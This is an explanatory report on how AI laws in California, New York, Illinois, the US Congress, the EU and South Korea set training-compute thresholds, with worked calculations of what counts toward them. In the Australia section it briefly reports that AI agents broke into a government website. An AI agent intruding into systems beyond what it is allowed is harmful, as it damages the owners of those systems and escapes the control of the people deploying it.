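Failed runs are also missing. Suppose a run goes wrong and the developer returns to a copy saved a week earlier, discarding the results of 10^25 operations. If the remaining operations total 9.5 × 10^25, the model exceeds 10^26 only if the discarded week counts. "The original training run" could mean everything the developer did from start to finish, or only the steps that produced the finished model. The definition describes a frontier model as one "trained using" a quantity of computing power, which slightly favours the narrower reading, since the developer did not use the discarded week's results. Small experiments with other models are easier to exclude because they train something else.

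SB 53 does not prescribe an estimation method either. One developer may estimate compute from the number of parameters and tokens, and another from records of how long and how fast its chips ran. The two totals can differ when a developer recalculates intermediate results during training, because the chips do that work but the 6ND formula does not count it. If the company recalculated all of its intermediate results during pre-training, its chips performed about 1.12 × 10^26 operations in that stage alone, while the formula gives 8.4 × 10^25.

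The text also has no margin of error. The example's total of 1.09 × 10^26 is 9% above the threshold, so if the company has overestimated by 10%, the model does not qualify. SB 1047 used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which would have given some protection to an honest estimate of the cost, but not of the compute. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false or misleading statements, but it applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and about following the safety framework. The exception does not cover a developer who miscounts and publishes nothing.

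Given this uncertainty, the safest option for a company below the revenue figure is to treat the model as a frontier model. This takes little extra work, because the law expressly allows the company to add the required facts to the model card it would publish anyway. A large developer has more at stake, since its safety framework must cover each of its frontier models. It would do better to write down its counting method and its treatment of doubtful items before it knows whether the total will exceed the threshold.

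Distilled models are outside the definition unless their own training passes 10^26 operations. A company could train a large model, use its outputs to train a much smaller one with 10^24 operations, and have to publish a transparency report only for the large model. In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need further legislation.

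### New York's two definitions

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it included the $100 million cost test and the clause on distilled models that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe. The March 2026 amendment removed both and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody will have to comply with the original definition.

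The amendment widened the definition in one respect and narrowed it in another. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $75 million. That is too little to meet the original definition, but the model is a frontier model under the amended one. A small model distilled from a frontier model could meet the original definition even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. It does not meet the amended definition, because its developer counts only the operations used to train it.

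Removing the clause on distilled models gave up some useful coverage, but how much depends on who does the distilling. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, and if the company is large enough, the state can still require a safety framework from it. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of somebody else's frontier model has no frontier model of its own, so it has no duties under the Act.

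There was also a practical reason to remove the distillation clause. To apply such a clause, a developer has to know which model its own was distilled from and whether that model qualified, but the other developer may keep its compute count secret. The federal diffusion rule needed complicated conditions to count the larger model's operations. New York's amended definition is easier to apply, and a developer can usually do so from its own records.

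### Illinois and Utah

Illinois's SB 315 has the same compute threshold and revenue figure as California's SB 53, so a developer that has already counted its training compute for California will rarely get a different answer in Illinois. It should still compare what the two laws say about later training before relying on the California figure, because any difference there could change the total.

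A bill in Utah, HB 286, used the same two numbers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed". The White House objected to the bill as a whole, and the news report mentions no dispute over the definition of a frontier model. By then, California's combination of a compute threshold and a revenue test had become a common starting point for state legislators of both parties.

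### The federal FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a national definition in a frontier-model bill. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft they released earlier in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The bill's wording is close to SB 53's, but the drafters introduced several errors and one substantial change.

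#### The number and the stages

The most visible error in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft dated 22 July, is in its compute threshold. The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than "10✖26 integer or floating-point operations", which literally means 260 operations. The drafters plainly meant 10^26, the figure given in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Obernolte introduced the bill the next day as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). Published descriptions of the introduced bill also give 10^26, but the official text of H.R. 9925 is a better source than the draft for quoting the definition.

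The draft also contains an incorrect cross-reference. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the specifications in "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered. Since *l* is the twelfth letter and paragraph (12) defines a frontier model, the drafters evidently changed letters to numbers without updating the reference. Other references in the draft follow the same pattern, so a court could easily work out which paragraph is meant.

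The clause on later training is a more serious problem. Like SB 53, the draft counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it replaces California's "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting users fine-tune the model.

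That definition suits the draft's rule about when to publish a new report, but it makes little sense in a rule for counting operations. Releasing a model's weights takes no training. Continued pre-training can take 3 × 10^25 operations without changing how the developer deploys the model, and may therefore not be a substantial modification. The defined term also applies only to models that are already frontier models, while the counting rule has to work for a model still below the threshold. A developer could count the continued pre-training toward the total anyway, because the draft, like SB 53, only lists what the total "includes". The draft directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, and those criteria could fix the mismatch.

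#### Spending as well as revenue

Obernolte and Trahan's main change is to the test for large developers, which combines revenue with spending on AI development, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending over the preceding 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. Developers would check their status on the first day of every month.

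The result can differ from California's in either direction, as the examples of three imaginary companies show. Each company has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and the figures for each include its affiliates.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Status under SB 53 | Status under the FRONTIER draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
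| Start-up financed by investors | $40 million | $70 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
| Retail group with a small AI laboratory | $3 billion | $9 billion | $600 million | Large | Frontier developer |
| Established AI company | $6 billion | $9 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large |

The federal test seems better at identifying which companies are working at the frontier. It would cover a heavily funded laboratory that has not yet sold much, and exclude a large corporate group for which AI is a sideline. It is harder to apply, because a company must decide which salaries, chips and security costs are "attributable" to AI development. The draft's definition of an affiliate also needs correcting, because it covers control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, omits a parent company that owns the developer directly.

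#### Status

H.R. 9925 is not law. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced. The July version would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targeted.

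On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then the New York and Illinois definitions will be in effect alongside California's.

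## Testing a model against the EU's 10^23 criterion

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no number. The European Commission later added the EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a quick way to judge whether a model meets the definition, and the definition prevails when the two conflict. The US state laws instead make their threshold a requirement, so a model that has not passed 10^26 operations cannot be a frontier model in California.

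Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Providers of qualifying models must document them for the Commission's AI Office and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

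### The two parts of the criterion

The Commission thought it impossible to list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do, and it wanted a test that small companies could apply. Under the criterion in its guidelines, a model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and must be able to generate language, images from text, or video from text. Language can be text, including computer code, or audio, including speech.

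The European Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do fewer things, but the Commission included those that work from text because they can produce almost any picture a user describes.

Short summaries tend to leave out part of the criterion. An EU announcement, reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, mentions only language, so the developer of an image generator could wrongly conclude that its model is exempt. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists "language/images/audio", which would cover a model that produces only instrumental music, although the guidelines count audio only if it contains language.

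### Counting only parameter updates

For this test, a developer counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This includes pre-training and fine-tuning. Forward passes during both also count, because the Commission's sample calculations use the 6ND formula, which includes them. The total excludes some compute included in the cumulative count for the 10^25 threshold, such as compute used to generate private synthetic data.

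Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The company's own unpublished model, which has 20 billion parameters, generated one trillion of those tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that took 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Including this compute brings the cumulative count to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the criterion uses the narrower count of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so the model does not meet it.

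Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. If the same company uses 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate attempts and 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train on them, the total is 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP without generating the attempts and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP with it. The guidelines do not make clear whether generating an attempt contributes "directly" to the update that follows, so a company in this position would be safer counting the attempts.

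### Why 10^23

The 10^23 criterion is based on recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. According to the recital, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if their developers trained them on "a large amount of data" by self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts. The recital does not specify how much data is large, so the Commission estimated how much compute developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters.

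The European Commission first proposed a criterion of 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025). It based this figure on four unnamed models: three language models, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and an image generator trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

In July the Commission raised the threshold tenfold. It explained that academic groups and research non-profits had trained some of the earlier examples only for research, so these did not represent the models the Act should cover. It dropped the two examples with the lowest compute totals, kept the other two and added six.

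| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (image generator) | 1 billion | Estimated from chip use | 10^23 |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
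| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | Estimated from chip use | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Example A has almost four times the one billion parameters in recital 98, but its training compute is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, its developer would have had to train it on about 4.4 trillion tokens, a third more than it used. Example C has fewer than a billion parameters but exceeds the threshold because it was trained on eleven times as much text as A.

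A language model with exactly one billion parameters must train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.67 × 10^13), which is a great deal of text for such a small model. The Commission nevertheless describes 10^23 as typical for models of this size trained on large amounts of data. Only two of its eight examples have one billion parameters. One generates images, and the other, H, used six and a half times the threshold. The evidence fits a looser claim, that companies training small models for wide use now tend to use at least 10^23 FLOP. Even that claim depends on which models the Commission chose. Three months earlier, a different selection had given a figure ten times lower.

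Example G also shows that training can use a large amount of compute without a large data set. Its developer had only 61 billion tokens and trained on them 164 times. The compute for every repetition counts, although recital 98 refers to the amount of data.

By around the time the guidelines appeared, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

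### Exceptions in both directions

A model can meet the criterion without being general-purpose, if "exceptionally" it lacks the range of abilities in the Act's definition. A model that fails the criterion can be general-purpose if, again exceptionally, it has them. The Commission illustrates the rule with specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model is made for | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
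|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes, because it generates text | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech | No |
| Composing music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes, because it sings words | No |
| Making sound effects, with some low-quality speech | Yes, because it generates speech | No |
| Sharpening or repairing images | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
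| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | No |

For models that meet the criterion, the answer in the last column holds only if the model can do nothing beyond its narrow task. A company might build a transcription tool by adding audio input to a general language model. If the tool can still answer questions and write essays, it is not a narrow model, even though the company sells it for transcription.

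The image cases do not quite fit the wording of the criterion, which covers images made from text, because a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The April paper covered any model that could generate images and already included the sharpening example, so the Commission probably kept that paper's reasoning when it narrowed the criterion. The sharpening model is outside the rules on either reading.

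Two other changes since April affect developers more. The consultation paper treated a model trained only on code as a likely exception, on the view that coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final text counts code as text and omits that example, so the developer of such a model can still argue that it is too narrow to be general-purpose but can no longer cite an official example. The April presumption did not cover a model trained only on speech, and the Commission used test scores to show that such a model was general. A speech model now meets the criterion directly, because speech is language.

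The guidelines give no example of the opposite exception, a model below the threshold that is still general-purpose. The closest case is a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP. The Commission places it outside the rules partly because of its low total and partly because, as the Commission specifies, it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider with a model like example A, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, therefore cannot rely on the compute total alone if the model writes, translates, summarises and answers questions well.

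### Objections from the consultation

Some respondents rejected compute as the measure. In its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute that provides information services to researchers, compared the threshold to regulating a plastic product by how long the manufacturer heated the plastic, when what matters is whether the product has a sharp edge. It pointed out that, besides distillation, a small model can gain ability by looking up documents as it answers, which adds little to its training compute. It also expected companies to design models that stay just below the threshold.

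The institute's main example does not support its case well. It cited OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly has about 8 billion parameters, as a capable model that might escape the proposed threshold of 10^22 FLOP. By the usual formula, a model that size passes 10^22 FLOP after about 210 billion tokens and 10^23 after 2.1 trillion. The developer of example A trained a model half as large on 3.3 trillion tokens, so o4-mini would very likely pass both thresholds.

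FIZ Karlsruhe made the better objection that the Commission was inconsistent, because it declined to list the tasks that make a model general but was willing to exempt models whose tasks were narrow. The final guidelines have the same inconsistency. An official can recognise a model that only transcribes speech without knowing exactly how many tasks would make a model general, which partly answers the objection. But this helps little with a coding model, which is neither clearly narrow nor clearly general.

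The institute suggested using a combination of benchmarks instead. Developers already publish their scores to attract customers, so they would have little reason to lower them to avoid regulation. If the Commission insisted on compute, the institute wanted two thresholds. Models below the lower threshold would be exempt, models above the higher one would be covered, and officials would weigh other factors for those in between.

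The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, also objected. It warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers, and it asked for a more flexible approach based on risk (BSA, 2025). Flexibility might produce better decisions about individual models, but it would make those decisions harder for companies to predict, and legal uncertainty was one of BSA's own objections to the threshold.

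The Commission did not answer these submissions individually in the guidelines. It kept compute as "the most suitable approach at present", raised the threshold and dropped the formal presumption it had proposed. In April it had called benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably, but in July it left open the possibility of using them later and promised to keep looking for other measures that smaller companies could apply easily. It did not adopt the two thresholds, so no compute total is low enough to guarantee that a model is exempt.

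### Legal weight and current text

Under the April proposal, a model above the threshold would have been presumed general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a model below it would have been presumed not to be. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two texts and records the change from a rebuttable presumption to "an indicative criterion". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, also a law firm's note, still describes the final version as a rebuttable presumption. The difference could matter in a close case, because a presumption settles who loses when the evidence is inconclusive and the final criterion does not. The Act's 10^25 threshold does create a presumption.

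Because the guidelines are not binding, a provider that disagrees with the criterion can ignore it and argue from the definition in Article 3(63), which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively. This is risky because the European Commission alone enforces these duties, and the criterion will guide its enforcement, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

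The AI Office will probably question a provider with a borderline model before imposing any fine. It has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. That report is based on the office's published answers to common questions. In those discussions, evidence of what the model can do would be as useful as the compute estimate, since the Commission accepts that every model needs an individual assessment.

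The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025, and the official text is on their download page. The page listed no amended version on 1 May 2026, and a Mayer Brown note still gave 10^23 as the current figure on 30 July. The note also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these conflict with the Commission's page and are not evidence of a second edition.

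The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, lists the duties of general-purpose model providers among those that already apply. The 10^23 figure therefore appears to be unchanged in December 2026. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines without new legislation, so a provider whose model is close to 10^23 should check the guidelines' download page before relying on the figure.

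## Compute criteria in South Korea and other countries

South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure that the US states also use. To come under the law, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. A system below 10^26 has no safety duties under this rule, however capable it is, whereas under the EU guidelines a model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose.

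### Act, decree, notice and guidelines

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires the company responsible for a covered system to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that fills in the Act's details, sets the compute threshold. A ministerial notice, which ranks below the decree, explains how to carry out the duties. Guidelines rank below the notice and provide methods, examples and forms. The guidelines are not binding, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary of the September 2025 drafts, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

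The notice has taken the longest, and the ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. In its comments on the draft, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to wait. Companies were then working from the Act, the decree and the non-binding guidelines. The draft's counting rules, described below, may have changed or may not have been adopted, so it is worth checking their status before relying on them.

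According to Chambers (2025), Article 23(1) of the draft decree covered systems trained with a cumulative total of at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The minister would set the other criteria in a notice, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk. In later accounts, all three conditions appear in the decree itself.

English summaries differ on whether exactly 10^26 operations meets the threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, uses "exceeding", while the law firm Cooley uses "at least". Cooley is right, because the Korean rule uses a word that means "or more". As with the US diffusion rule, the difference hardly matters in practice. Andrew Eichen's article on the final decree and guidelines contains a more serious error, because it gives the threshold in operations "per second".

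The unit could matter more than the wording of the threshold. The draft decree referred to floating-point operations and did not mention integer ones. Read literally, it would exclude the 8-bit integer operations in the earlier example of a mixed-format run, and the model would fall below 10^26. The draft notice refers more broadly to all computation related to training, but a notice ranks below the decree and probably could not widen the decree's unit. A developer who relied on the literal reading would have to defend it even though it defeats the rule's purpose.

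The Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee reports that the drafters drew on legal developments in the United States, the EU and Japan (BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025)). The firm does not trace the 10^26 figure to any of them, although the US had used the same number since 2023.

### The two other conditions

*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, explains that a system must meet all three conditions. Both the draft decree and the rule now in force join the conditions with "and". Some summaries give a different impression. Cooley mentions only the compute threshold, so its readers could conclude that every system above 10^26 is covered. Baker Botts describes the drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would let the ministry regulate smaller systems too.

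The condition about state-of-the-art technology makes the test relative. If computing becomes cheaper, ordinary models will eventually pass 10^26 operations, and a law with only a fixed threshold will cover more and more of them. The Korean condition could exclude those models. However, it is less certain than a fixed threshold because it sets no number, and it is unclear whether a system that qualifies in 2026 would still qualify after newer systems overtake it.

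The condition about harm could be very wide or quite narrow, depending largely on how officials interpret "broad and serious". BSA, objecting to the draft's definition of a reportable accident, points out that the fundamental rights in South Korea's constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property. The point also applies here, since a chatbot with millions of users could plausibly affect several of these rights. A developer would have a good argument that a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations does not meet the condition, but a much weaker argument for a general language model trained with as much compute.

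It is also unclear whether the test applies to a model or to a system built from models. Chambers describes the draft decree as covering an "AI system", but the operations are used to train a model, which may be part of hundreds of systems. Suppose a company sells an assistant that combines a language model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and a video model trained with 4 × 10^25. Neither model reaches the threshold, but their combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. BSA asked the ministry to apply the duties to models only, in which case they would not apply here.

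### What "cumulative" includes

Article 3(2) of the draft notice is the most detailed Korean provision on which computation to count. As BSA quotes it, the total includes all computation related to training, "including data preprocessing and fine-tuning". A second sentence lets the developer exclude computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance.

The first sentence of the Korean draft counts more computation than the US texts do. The diffusion rule let a developer leave out the computation used to collect and curate data, but the Korean draft expressly includes preprocessing. The sentence is also broad enough to cover the attempts a model generates during its own reinforcement learning, which California's SB 53 does not mention. It probably covers generating synthetic data with another model, since the only purpose of that computation is training.

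Suppose a company uses an existing model with 100 billion parameters to filter low-quality material out of 60 trillion tokens of web text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The company then trains its own model and abandons one run after a fault.

| Item | Operations | Treatment under the draft notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 × 10^25 | Counts |
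| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 7 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Filtering the training text | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts as preprocessing |
| Abandoned run | 6 × 10^24 | Excludable if it did not improve the model |
| Total without the abandoned run | 1.04 × 10^26 | Above the threshold |

Without the filtering, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25, below the threshold. The company could hardly exclude the filtering as useless, because it filtered the text to train a better model.

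The exclusion is hard to apply because, according to BSA, the draft does not define a material contribution. An abandoned run is easy to classify, but a small experiment that leads the developer to reject a design is harder. The experiment adds nothing directly to the final model, yet it may have kept the developer from building a worse one. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may leave its test scores unchanged or lower them. The developer could then argue that this computation did not improve performance, although the first sentence names fine-tuning as something to count.

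A developer also cannot know in advance which computation will be useless. An estimate made before training would have to include every planned run, and the developer could subtract the failed ones only afterwards, so the total under this rule can fall as well as rise during development. The developer would need records of what each run contributed and how long it lasted.

### Fine-tuning by another company

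Fine-tuning by a second company can bring an AI under the Korean rule. Article 3(1)(2) of the draft notice places all the Article 32 duties on any company that makes an AI a covered one by substantially modifying it. Since fine-tuning counts towards the total, a company could cross the threshold by adding fairly little compute to another company's model. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and license it to a second company, which fine-tunes it with another 1.2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. If the fine-tuned model meets the other two conditions and the change is substantial, the second company has all the duties, while the laboratory has none because its own model is below the threshold.

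BSA objects that this burdens the company that knows least about how the AI was made. Article 32 requires risk assessment throughout the system's life, including the original training, but fine-tuning a model does not give a company access to the training data or the original test results. BSA wants the second company to be responsible only for the risks its own changes create. The objection is sound, and it also applies to counting compute. The second company cannot add its 1.2 × 10^25 to a figure the laboratory keeps secret, so it would need an outside estimate or a licence clause requiring disclosure.

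The draft notice does not define a substantial modification, but the guidelines that accompanied the final decree give examples. According to Eichen, they include retraining a third or more of the parameters (the article says "retaining", almost certainly a slip), fine-tuning that alters the system's scope or risk profile, and changing its architecture. Two other examples involve no training: integrating the system with a high-impact AI (the Act's category for uses such as healthcare and hiring) and deploying it in a new setting that expands its use.

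Those last two examples make sense only because the test has three parts. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might at first serve a narrow purpose with little effect on anyone's rights. If another company then built it into a system for approving loans, the system could meet the condition about harm with no further training. A company that adapts a large model therefore needs to check how it will use the model as well as its own compute.

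### Estimation methods and deadlines

The guidelines cover measurement in more detail than any of the US texts. According to BKL, the 2025 draft covered when to assess cumulative compute, which components to include and how to calculate them. Baker Botts lists three methods: theoretical estimation, an empirical or statistical method, and hardware logs. Theoretical estimation presumably uses the model's design and the amount of data, as the 6ND formula does, while the hardware log method presumably uses records of what the chips did.

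These methods can give different totals for the same run, for instance when a developer recalculates intermediate results to save memory. Under the draft notice, the developer could argue for excluding the repeated calculations because they do not improve the model. Excluding them would bring the count from the logs back to the formula's figure.

Neither law firm mentions a margin of error, or a rule for choosing between methods when one puts a model above the threshold and another puts it below. The safest course for a developer in that position is to record both totals and the reasons for preferring one. The ministry also runs a help desk that advises companies on whether their systems are covered.

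Eichen explains that a developer has three months to submit its safety documents after determining that a system meets the criteria, and one month after a modification that increases risk or the discovery of a new risk. Because the three-month period starts with the developer's own determination, a company could delay the deadline by delaying its assessment.

### Whether any model meets the test

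At a briefing in January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. He described the safety duty as a precaution for far more powerful systems in the future, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). The broadcaster SBS reported slightly more cautiously in *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* that "in effect" no model had reached the standard.

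Neither report gives a compute figure for any model. Officials may have believed that no developer had yet used 10^26 operations, or that some had but their systems failed another condition. This matters to developers now because the first explanation would stop applying once anyone used that much compute, while the second would depend on how the ministry interprets the other conditions. The statement also covered only systems that existed in January. In November, 김 described the same three conditions and named no system that met them, which is weak evidence that the government's view has not changed.

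The ministry has had little occasion to check companies' compute counts. It promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it generally will not investigate or fine companies. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Even after the grace period, fines cannot exceed 30 million won (about $20,300), and the ministry can impose them for a safety violation only if a company ignores an order to correct it (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A company whose count is close to the threshold therefore faces far less financial risk in South Korea than in the EU.

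The threshold may change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of academics, industry associations and civic organisations to propose improvements to the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them.

### Australia and other countries

Australia plans a law for frontier AI companies that want to do business there, with independent evaluations, mandatory incident reports and a new regulator. According to 김, the government has not yet decided which companies or models the law will cover, so developers have no Australian compute threshold to measure against. The government said OpenAI had told it in September that AI agents had broken into a government website, and it announced the planned law after this incident.

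Developers cannot infer the law in China, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, Vietnam, Brazil, Taiwan or Kazakhstan from the Korean rule. A developer active in any of these places should check the current statutes and pending bills there for a separate compute criterion.

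## Deciding what is one model and one training run

Whether a developer exceeds a threshold can depend on how many models its operations are divided among. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations over two years and releases three versions of a product. If the versions count as one model, that model exceeds the US states' threshold of 10^26, but if they count as three models with 4 × 10^25 operations each, none of them does.

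Developers rarely start from scratch, so it is hard to decide where one model or training run ends and the next begins. They continue training an old model, copy its weights into a new one, average the weights of several models, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A company close to a compute threshold also has a reason to choose the boundary that gives the lowest total.

### The EU model lifecycle

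In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, counts as work on the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

The Commission chose this broad approach because distillation, quantisation and merging make finer distinctions difficult to draw. Under its April 2025 draft, a provider's further training of its own model would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. A provider that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and later added 4 × 10^24 would have had two models under the draft, but has one model with a total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the final text. Orrick notes that only companies other than the original provider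 can now create a new model by modifying an existing one.

A provider with one model instead of several has somewhat less paperwork, because it updates its existing documentation and continues its risk assessment instead of starting both again. However, the model's compute total never resets.

A provider could argue that its own modified model is a new model, because recital 97 of the AI Act describes models as being "modified or fine-tuned into new models" without specifying who modifies them. The Commission relies on that recital only for modifications by other companies, but its guidelines are not binding. The argument is still weak for the 10^25 threshold, because the Act itself applies that threshold to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

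The guidelines do not settle how to count compute when a provider trains several versions from one base model. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes a coding version and a medical version, each with another 2 × 10^24. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, but all the training together took 1.1 × 10^25. If both versions are the same model, the provider should arguably add everything up and notify the Commission. However, the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the medical training contributed nothing to the coding version. Counting each version separately therefore seems more sensible.

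### Merged and inherited weights

If a provider merges or averages the weights of existing models, or starts a new training run from existing weights, the European Commission includes the compute used to train those weights in the resulting model's cumulative total. Copying an old model's weights into a new one therefore does not remove the old model's compute from the total.

The Commission makes no exception for weights that anyone can download. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, instead recommend leaving out the compute behind open resources, because records of how they were made are often inconsistent and their capabilities are already available to everyone. They recognise that a developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model, downloading it again and counting only the rest of the training. They therefore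 recommend counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before development began. A developer could avoid this rule by waiting seven months, though that is a long delay for a company trying to stay at the frontier.

It is less clear whether inherited compute counts towards the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP and trains it further with 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission states its rule on inherited weights only for the cumulative count, and the lower threshold counts only compute used to update parameters. The earlier training did update the parameters the company inherited, which supports counting both amounts, for a total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The company could reply that those updates were to a different model.

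### The EU's one-third rule

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, a fallback value applies:

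| What the modifying company knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Only that the original is a model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

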